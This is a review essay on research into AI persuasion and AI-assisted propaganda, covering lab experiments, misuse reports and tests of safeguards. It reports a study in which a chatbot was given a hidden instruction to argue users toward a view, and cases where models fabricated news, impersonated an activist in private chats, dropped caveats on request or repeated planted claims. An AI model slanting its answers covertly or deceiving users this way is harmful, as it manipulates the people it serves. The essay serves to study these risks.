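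*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most persuasion works by presenting evidence that something is in a person's interest, and that emotional manipulation is optional. If so, a very capable model could be highly persuasive without manipulating anyone. The experiments support Binder on the importance of evidence, but participants responded to claims that looked like evidence, whether or not they were true.

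### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the facts-and-evidence instruction.

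The researchers tried hard to find worthy opponents. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the ten policy issues, and paid them to prepare. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, half of whom had held at least 10,000 or so such conversations in their careers. The top performers in these three groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat every group:

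| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who began on the opposite side, 48 percent ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various human groups. No individual human clearly outperformed the AI average.

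Next, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, and the average shift they produced rose to 9.7 points. That improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

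The coached debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers held its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and the estimated difference between it and the debaters was then zero, give or take 1.7 points.

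Because the researchers decided at random who would talk to the slower AI, this experiment is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation across instructions. It shows that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write in the time available. But the limit reduced words, speed and factual claims together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the claims from the rest. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. At the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim, the loss should have been 7.5 points. The actual loss was smaller, so if claims are the cause, later ones must add less than early ones.

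The tie between the coached debaters and the AI is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they still made fewer than five, while the AI made 12. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else that persuaded people. A cleaner experiment would fix the length and speed of replies and vary only the number of claims.

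Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised £824,297 over seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves, yet participants rated it above the canvassers on emotional effect as well as on information, so facts about children in need may have moved people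 by themselves. But participants also rated the AI higher on everything else, so the ratings seem to reflect general approval more than a judgement of its methods.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the study overstates this result because people may treat a fraction of a pound very differently from a real donation. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, so they could not use the voice, face and uniform that help them raise money on a doorstep, while the model had no such disadvantage. The experiment shows that AI is better at persuasion by text chat, an increasingly common medium, but it does not compare AI with professionals doing their usual job.

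In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. If the shift in opinion had kept shrinking by 60 percent a month, as it did for GPT-4o's participants in the first month of the earlier study, only 1 percent would have remained after five months. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, so the fading evidently slows and leaves a small lasting change.

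### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested an assistant that people used for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

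The covert group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. The control group and the third group used the same chatbot without the instruction. Each member of the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

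Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion toward the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21 percent of votes in the intended direction, and the covert campaign about 1 percent, which could easily be chance.

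One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had read anything about it. The researchers then gave every group a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which raised that share to 60 percent by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

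Simple arithmetic shows how much this rarity matters. Being in the covert group raised the chance of meeting at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people it reached, its effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also weak, with a median of 54 words about basic income in each conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings met more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also did not show the effect building up.

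In a separate survey experiment with paid online volunteers, one open conversation about basic income shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. These effects were around twice those of the open conversation in the main study, so some of the gap between laboratory and real-world effects may come from who volunteers for surveys. Velez and colleagues also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models from four companies on immigration and the minimum wage, for the finding that Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than their competitors.

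The tenfold difference is exaggerated because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas many in the covert group had read their last argument days or weeks before. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Levers* experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month. That would be twice the effect of the covert arguments on the people they reached, rather than five times.

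Of the experiments described here, this one most closely resembles a company secretly slanting its assistant. People brought their own questions, nobody pointed them toward the topic, and the comparison group used an identical product. An assistant has its users' attention, but the experiment shows that they focus on whatever they came to ask about, so a conversation about planning a holiday, for example, leaves very little room to argue against basic income.

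The covert group also rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it and their actual use did not measurably change. A company that persuaded users covertly might lose some customers, but there was no sign of a large backlash in the experiment.

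Some features of the design probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Other features made persuasion harder. The chatbot's instruction was deliberately restrained, a filter removed some clumsy mentions before users saw them, and nobody had trained the models for the task. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. The chatbot always argued against the user's view, so the study did not measure how well it could strengthen opinions people already hold, which may be easier.

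The most important limit is that the chatbot's slant took one particular form, bringing a policy into conversations about something else. An assistant could instead slant its answers when people ask about the policy itself, or describe every unemployment chart a little more gloomily than the data justify. The same researchers ran a smaller test that was closer to this. In the familiarisation period, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to be positive about it or to give a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert campaign, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden slant can therefore work when the user is already discussing the subject, though here too the researchers had chosen the subject.

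### From the survey to the electorate

Few people now doubt that a chatbot can persuade somebody who engages with it in an argument. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls this the "easy" part. He thinks that getting people's attention is harder and will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. He cites an estimate by the political scientist Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI conversations cost between $48 and $75 for each voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Since the conversation itself costs almost nothing, nearly all of that money must go on finding voters and getting them to talk. AI would therefore make persuasion cheaper by a quarter to a half, a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

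In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects outside experiments and finds none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending, lost badly, and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. It got replies from 1.7 percent of them, and only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. Tadepalli also notes that foreign influence operations have failed to attract real audiences. He argues that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants have volunteered their attention and probably don't hold strong views.

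The text-message figures are the most useful of these because they can be combined with the experiments. At those rates, if a campaign sent its chatbot to a million voters, between 1,700 and 3,400 would have a long conversation. If each conversation were as effective as the open one about basic income, it would move 21 votes in every hundred, or about 360 to 710 in total. Applying the same rate to everyone who replied would raise the total to about 3,600, but many of them presumably sent only a line or two. An election between well-known parties would also be harder to influence than an obscure policy question. Such a campaign could matter in few races except those with a margin of a few hundred votes.

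Tadepalli's argument from the election result is much weaker. A party can spend more and still lose for other reasons, and nobody knows how it would have done without the advertisements. An AI-generated video is also just an advertisement that was cheaper to make, whereas the experiments found large effects for conversations, so disappointing results from videos don't contradict them. Simon and Tadepalli both describe some evidence from real elections, in which researchers had chatbots argue for leading candidates during campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects than those of typical political advertisements. But those voters, too, had agreed to take part in a study.

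Tadepalli asks whether anyone has seen a no-name account change somebody's mind. Readers are most likely to spot the clumsy bots, though, and a successful one would pass for a person with a good point. Casual observation is therefore weaker evidence that bots fail to persuade, but this doesn't show that successful bots exist.

Laboratory tests may underestimate how persuasive models can be. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on the kind of arguments people post to Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, they ranked around the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI comments to the forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. This was partly because the comments claimed false identities, in one case that of a rape victim. An ethics board would not normally allow such deception in a laboratory,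 but a propagandist would be willing to use it.

The Reddit test raises a real concern about skill, especially about fabrication. It doesn't address the point about attention, because people go to that forum to be argued with. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, including relationships and mass movements.

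The sceptics' case would weaken if people began bringing political questions to chatbots in large numbers. Velez and colleagues infer that opportunities for persuasion are rare from Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics and social issues more broadly about 6 percent. But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. If election questions were spread evenly, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week would ask at least one over eight weeks, or 80 conversations. The questions are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely and are hard to sway, which would make the true share lower. The share of users who ask such questions matters most for assessing the effect of slanted answers, but the published figures only count conversations.

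## What propaganda operations have done with these tools

Outside experiments, propagandists have to find their own audience, and records of their attempts are patchy. Many come from AI companies that caught customers using their products for propaganda. The most detailed record of the instructions given to an AI system exists because a Russian operation published some of them by mistake.

### Instructions left in the text

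Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that spreads invented or reframed news, largely through CopyCop, a network of imitation news websites. Two organizations described its French activities in 2025: VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 of the operation's French articles, collected from 84 websites, with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the same twelve months. The publisher of Ouest-France, a newspaper the campaign had impersonated, supplied the human-written articles, and some of the publisher's staff worked on the study.

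When an operator uses a model to rewrite an article, the output sometimes includes remarks about the task, which readers can see if nobody deletes them. Icard and colleagues used another model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, to search the articles for such remnants. It flagged 238 articles, about 9 percent of the collection, on 50 of the 84 websites. Of these, 115 contained comments on the source or the instructions, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. Another 81, mostly on one website, contained the model's claim to be an expert of some kind. The remaining 42 contained stray English.

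These counts are approximate because the researchers did not check the detector against human readers. Some of the English text is also weak evidence of language model use, since an invitation to subscribe to the latest posts could as easily have come from a website template.

The best evidence is an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It opens with the model's ten-point list of how it followed its instructions. According to this list, the operator wanted the model to extract an existing article and rewrite it in French, keeping the substance and the people but removing references to other media. The model also had to condemn Macron, the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, portray Vladimir Putin favorably, and emphasize France's economic problems if the source mentioned them.

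The operator had therefore settled much of the interpretation before the model received the article, leaving the model to attach a prescribed judgment to the story. In another article, the model turned a report about thefts of expensive bicycles into a charge that Macron's government had ignored the problem and so worsened an already critical economic situation. In Entman's terms, the rewriting supplied a culprit and a moral judgment. The thefts may have been real, but a fact-checker who confirmed them would not have addressed the article's main point, which was that the government was to blame.

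The list is better evidence of what the operator wanted than of what the model did. According to the list, the model added a direct condemnation of Macron, but the published article never names him. The article's criticism of Zelensky is mostly puzzlement that his statements do not always fit events. The list is also the model's summary of its instructions and may not use the operator's wording. At one point it pairs Macron's name with the French word for Wednesday, apparently by mistake.

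The article also keeps disowning the antisemitic conspiracy theory it repeats. Icard and colleagues regard these disclaimers as "figleaves", which make a text seem impartial while it spreads the accusation. That may be right, but a model that retained some caution from its training could produce the same disclaimers without anyone planning them.

One list isn't enough to establish that the operator used the same instructions for every article. The leaked remarks elsewhere make a shared set of instructions likely, but they don't show how many articles it applied to.

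The list also suggests that nobody read the article before it went online, which is close to the unattended propaganda factory that Olejnik described. But the operation made little use of a model's ability to vary its wording. Nearly 10 percent of its articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent in the Ouest-France collection. Such repetition had exposed older networks too.

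### Fewer quotations and more judgments

Icard and colleagues looked for the effects of the instructions across the whole collection. They measured sourcing by the share of an article's sentences that contained a quotation. The average was 11% in the propaganda and 32% in the human-written press. For articles of typical length, that is one or two sentences with quotations in the propaganda and nearly six in the press.

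An instruction to remove other media would help explain the gap. However, the program only looked for quotation marks, so it counted sarcastic phrases in quotation marks and missed paraphrased sources. Thin sourcing also occurs outside this pipeline. Icard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 35 percent of propaganda articles that VIGINUM identified in 2023 had adequate sources, compared with 80 percent of mainstream articles.

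For objectivity, they used a program that counts words and expressions of particular kinds:

*objectivity* = *O* / (*O* + *S*)

Here *O* is the number of factual markers, such as names, dates and quantities, plus some kinds of vague expression that the program does not treat as opinion. *S* is the number of subjective markers, including first-person pronouns and words that depend on degree or judgment. A text with 11 factual markers and 9 subjective ones would score 0.55, which was the average for the propaganda. The press averaged 0.74.

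The propaganda scored lower on 19 of the 20 most common topics. The exception was the Epstein scandal, the subject of the article with the leaked list. The score measures style, not truth, so an invented story could score well if it contained enough names and dates, and an honest editorial could score badly.

The propaganda was also more negative, as measured by three language models of different designs and a French dictionary of emotional words. The researchers divided each article into tenths and, using the model trained specifically to recognise sentiment, found that negativity increased toward the end of the propaganda articles. One would expect this if the pipeline kept the news and added a gloomy conclusion, as in the bicycle story.

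None of these differences isolates the effect of AI, because the two collections also differ in who wrote them and why. A human propagandist might also quote few sources and end on a gloomy note, and models may drop quotations whenever they paraphrase, even with no political purpose. For another part of the study, the researchers had seven models rewrite the Ouest-France articles under neutral instructions. They could have scored those rewrites for quotations and objectivity to see how much of the gap ordinary machine rewriting could produce.

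### Inferring the models from their edits

Insikt Group concluded that the operation ran on its own copies of Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta. Two of its three main candidates were versions that other developers had altered to stop them from refusing requests.

Icard and colleagues tested this with a method called RAIDAR, which relies on a habit of language models. Asked to improve a text, a model tends to change machine-written prose less than human prose, presumably because machine prose already resembles what it would write. The method scores the similarity between a text and its rewritten version as

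*similarity* = 1 − *edits* / *length of the longer text*

where *edits* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a model makes 200 such edits to an article and the longer version has 1,000 characters, the similarity is 0.8.

Seven models rewrote every article in both collections under seven different instructions. All three Llama-based candidates changed the propaganda less than the press articles, as Insikt Group's theory predicts. But so did Mistral, a French company's model, and Zephyr, which another developer built from Mistral, although neither was a candidate. The difference was largest for Mistral. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the press articles, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no clear difference.

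The result fits the operation having used Llama, but it would also fit Mistral. The method can only rank the models that researchers test. The propaganda also differed from the press in ways that might affect editing, such as fewer quotations. The leaked remarks are much more direct proof that a machine wrote at least some of the articles.

If Insikt Group is right that the operation used open-weight models, that matters more than which model it used, because it put the operation beyond AI companies' control. Olejnik expected this of serious operators. Researchers learned about this pipeline because its output was careless. The study does not measure how many people read the articles. All the websites have since shut down, and the collection contains only what was still online when the researchers gathered it.

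### Claude as a newsdesk

Unlike outside researchers, AI companies can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. Several used it as a sub-editor in a newsroom that already had human editors and an audience.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and social media posts by opposition figures. Claude turned this material into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the website of RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other outlets in Russia and Moldova then repeated them. Readers who saw the same story in several places could think that several newsrooms had confirmed it.

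Of the operations documented here, this one comes closest to using a machine to interpret a poll and frame it for a political purpose. Anthropic does not show the polls alongside the finished articles, so outsiders can't tell whether the editor selected from accurate numbers or misreported them. The same person also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

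Anthropic also describes a user in a Russian state media operation who told Claude to drop its caveats from a text and present everything as confirmed, although Claude had marked some claims as unverified. Presenting a rumour as established fact can slant a text without any emotional language.

The clearest case of framing on demand was a commercial network that seems to have supported whichever side was paying. Anthropic traced its roughly 70 fake local news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It rewrote the same news story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences, and added political angles to stories that had none.

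On 11 September 2025, the network's websites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. The timing helped reveal the network. As with Storm-1516, the operators were better at varying the framing than at hiding the common source.

The Iranian cases involved more planning than writing. Anthropic linked three accounts to state propaganda institutions: an organisation for cultural relations abroad, a propaganda office working from a seminary in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The accounts' users had Claude draft ministerial plans, databases of targets and systems of false personas, as well as the campaign doctrine that DiResta mentions. They also turned official intelligence bulletins into material for different audiences in six languages, and planned to expand to 20.

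Much of this work aimed to make state messages look like the views of foreign writers or ordinary citizens. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the users attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings. These attributions relied on trust that the Iranian government does not have with foreign readers and could not gain through word choice.

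A man in Bangladesh ran software that made Claude produce batches of fabricated headlines and stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. He explicitly wanted the material to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers, and he used it for livestreams aimed at people with limited literacy. He made at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Anthropic's account shows he expected angry language to work on this audience, but it includes no measure of whether it did.

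Other operators relied on tailoring and conversation. A platform built by a Turkish company used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Another operation, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, copied an activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved.

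That last case is more worrying than another fake website because it combines conversation, the most persuasive format in experiments, with a false identity. The secret Reddit test did the same, and here the contacts also thought they were talking to somebody they knew. But Anthropic could not say whether the conversations changed anybody's mind.

### Human fronts with AI paperwork

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns in which people did much of the persuading. A Russian group used a false identity, "Mia Clark", to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research institute in Latin America. As Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, local employees apparently did research there in good faith, unaware of the Russian connection. Much of what the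 institute published seems to have been their original work.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which Huo (2026) describes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* as keeping their bosses informed. They also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see its models producing campaign content. The operators may have written that content themselves or used another company's model.

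According to Antoniuk, fact-checkers examined some of the campaign's fabricated claims, and officials publicly denied them. Those reactions are better evidence of reach than the operators' own reports, because operators have an obvious reason to exaggerate their success to superiors and can use a language model to do so fluently.

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered their articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, counting republished ones, in about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

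Editors therefore gave the campaign a potential audience that its comments could not get. One outlet that published articles by the invented journalists had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but OpenAI did not report how many people opened the articles. The company thought both campaigns closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

### How far the campaigns spread

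Both companies rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russian campaign in Latin America was the first Category Five campaign OpenAI had disrupted. *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the Iranian campaign was rated Category Four. The table compares these ratings with some of Anthropic's.

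| Operation | What the operators used AI for | Category | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts that looked spontaneous | One | None beyond the campaign's own circle |
| LKM's fake news websites | Rewriting news with a chosen slant | Two | 8,913 articles, little visible engagement |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | False headlines and stories | Three | Videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience |
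| Three Iranian institutions | Planning, false personas, adapted bulletins | Three | Channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and other platforms |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff management | Four | Daily FM broadcasts |
| Invented Iranian journalists | Improving articles, pitches to editors | Four | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
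| Russian front in Latin America | Internal reports, forged documents | Five | Fact-checks and official denials |

The campaigns that spread furthest had a radio station, willing editors or a staffed institute, while the network with thousands of articles in 20 languages stayed in Category Two. Seven selected cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the argument that distribution is harder to get than text. Persuasion may also be only a small part of an operation's AI use. The Russian manager of the radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

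OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to translate and write posts for its own channels and for accounts with no visible link to it. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that OpenAI attributed a campaign's impact more to the accounts' reach and coordination than to its use of AI. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some operations that relied on large amounts of low-quality, provocative AI content got minimal engagement.

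A more direct comparison comes from DCWeekly, a Russian-backed website that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, a team led by Morgan Wack of Clemson examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators adopted AI. Output doubled while the articles remained as persuasive, which is good evidence that automation can increase production without weakening the propaganda. But publishing twice as many articles will not change more minds if people read no more of them than before.

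The table is not good evidence that AI propaganda usually fails. Some of the ratings are low because Anthropic stopped the operations before they had time to build an audience. The table would also omit any operation that attracted real readers and never aroused suspicion. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse.

Each company also sees only its own service. Anthropic can watch an operator plan a campaign, but once the content is published, it depends on outside research and public reporting. A campaign may use Claude for articles, another company's model for images and a downloaded model for whatever both companies would refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both have missed the Storm-1516 websites. Because each company's view is limited, a rise in published cases could mean either that propagandists are using AI more or that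 companies are looking harder.

The Breakout Scale measures where a message travelled, so a false story that prompts a government denial ranks high even if nobody believed it. A private conversation ranks at the bottom even if it changes somebody's vote.

### Planted claims in an assistant's answer

A website without human readers may still have influence if an AI assistant reads it. LKM's articles, for example, were designed to improve the websites' search rankings. Assistants that search the web are most exposed to propaganda in a data void, where a propagandist's version is almost the only one available.

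*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of this weakness by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned websites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

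Those figures are nearly equal, but they include answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 percent and Mistral in 20 percent. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of them and Mistral in 48 percent. Across all 128 answers, Claude therefore presented a claim as fact in about 20 percent and Mistral in about 34 percent.

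One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. In one instance, Mistral answered that it had, citing the Russian defence ministry without caveat. Claude also reported the ministry's claim but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. The two answers would leave a reader with very different impressions.

GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times and got four categories of answer. Mistral sometimes answered that there was no evidence of a Russian takeover and sometimes stated the takeover as settled fact. A user who asks once sees only one of these answers and can't tell from it that another user may get the opposite.

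Missing coverage is a reason to doubt a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. GDI says mainstream media did not report the capture of Volnoye because it had not happened. But news organisations can also miss a small village changing hands during a war. Claude's answer was suitable either way, because Claude told the user where the claim came from and what coverage was missing.

The rates apply only to questions that GDI picked because good sources were scarce, and the test does not show how often real users ask about such topics. A subject that few journalists cover may also interest few voters. The danger would be greater in the first hours after a major event, when many people are asking and reliable reports have yet to appear.

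GDI also tried hiding 191 listed websites from Claude's searches. This cut the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, at 10 before and 13 after, though the sample was too small to detect a modest change. Other pages may have already copied the claims. If so, laundering a story through many outlets helps it get past blocklists as well as sceptical readers.

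### Attention without belief

The Clemson study of Storm-1516's stories about Zelensky measured attention rather than persuasion, and tracked the stories from social media into Google searches. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix, two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, explain how they separated Russian stories from ordinary conversation.

The operation launders a story in three stages. First, it invents the story and posts it online. Then it pays or persuades influencers to introduce the story to people who would like it to be true. Finally, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from. The 11 stories accused Zelensky and his wife of living in luxury through corruption, and several contained a word that nobody had connected with him before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht".

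Those words made the story traceable. The researchers counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelensky and calculated what share also contained the telltale word. That share was close to zero before the yacht story appeared, so they could attribute nearly all of the later increase to the story. They needed only the counts for this, but they also read a large sample of posts to check that nothing strange was inflating them. This method measures the story's spread among real posts far better than an operator's boast or a list of websites could.

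The method counts posts that mock the yacht story along with posts from people who believe it, because both contain the same word. The researchers also studied stories that were already well documented, and a story that nobody noticed was less likely to be documented. Their average of 8 percent of the conversation in the following week may therefore be higher than the average for all the stories Storm-1516 invents.

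A story's share of the conversation also does not show that other subjects lost attention. Suppose people normally post 100,000 messages about Zelensky in a week, and a planted story adds another 8,700. The story would make up 8 percent of the total even though every other discussion continued as before. It would have displaced other posts only if the total grew by less than the number of posts about the story.

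Linvill argues that changing what people discuss can be as powerful as changing what they believe. Politicians may mistake discussion for belief and act on it. An operation could then affect policy without shifting public opinion enough for a survey to detect, so the small or fleeting shifts in some persuasion experiments would not show that such operations are harmless.

This is plausible, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because if any discussion counts as success, even a story that everybody ridicules has succeeded. The argument needs evidence that the discussion had an effect, such as an official changing a decision, or a debate about aid to Ukraine turning to yachts instead of weapons. The official denials in Latin America are a modest example. Governments there had to spend time answering false stories, and each denial may have brought the story to people who had never heard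 it.

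## Tests of technical safeguards

Researchers have tested technical safeguards that act on the model that writes a message, on the finished text, or on the screen where somebody reads it. Several work well against inflammatory wording or false claims, but few would stop a true, one-sided message such as the alarming burglary story.

### Training a model not to write propaganda

Some models write propaganda when asked and others refuse, even when the same company made them. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three older models to write propaganda based on the main claims of 1,000 news articles. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, judged 99 percent of the articles written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and by Mistral Small 3 to be propaganda, and 77 percent of those by Llama 3.1. GPT-4, two other OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the request.

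The researchers also trained classifiers to look for six techniques, sentence by sentence:

- name-calling
- loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional implications
- doubt, which questions somebody's credibility
- appeals to fear
- flag-waving, which plays on national or group feeling
- exaggeration or minimisation

The analysis excludes the propaganda technique of doubt because the classifier and human readers seldom agreed on it. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as human propagandists and used flag-waving three times as often. Llama used name-calling only about a third as often as human propagandists.

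The researchers told GPT-4o that it was a factual assistant and must not produce propaganda. When they then asked it for propaganda, the classifier still flagged 99 percent of the articles. Since the instruction did not work, they retrained Llama 3.1 using pairs of articles that made the same claim, one plainly and one as propaganda, and compared three training methods.

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the plain articles, which the model learns to imitate when somebody asks for propaganda. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both articles in each pair and trains the model to make the plain one more likely relative to the propaganda. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation and comparison in one process. It rewards the model for imitating the plain article and for raising the ratio of that article's odds to the propaganda's odds. If a model gives a text probability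 *p*, the odds of that text are *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, if the plain article had a probability of 0.2 and the propaganda 0.5, their odds would be 0.25 and 1, and the ratio would start at 0.25.

Jose and colleagues then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new claims:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles judged to be propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 77% | 24.1 |
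| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

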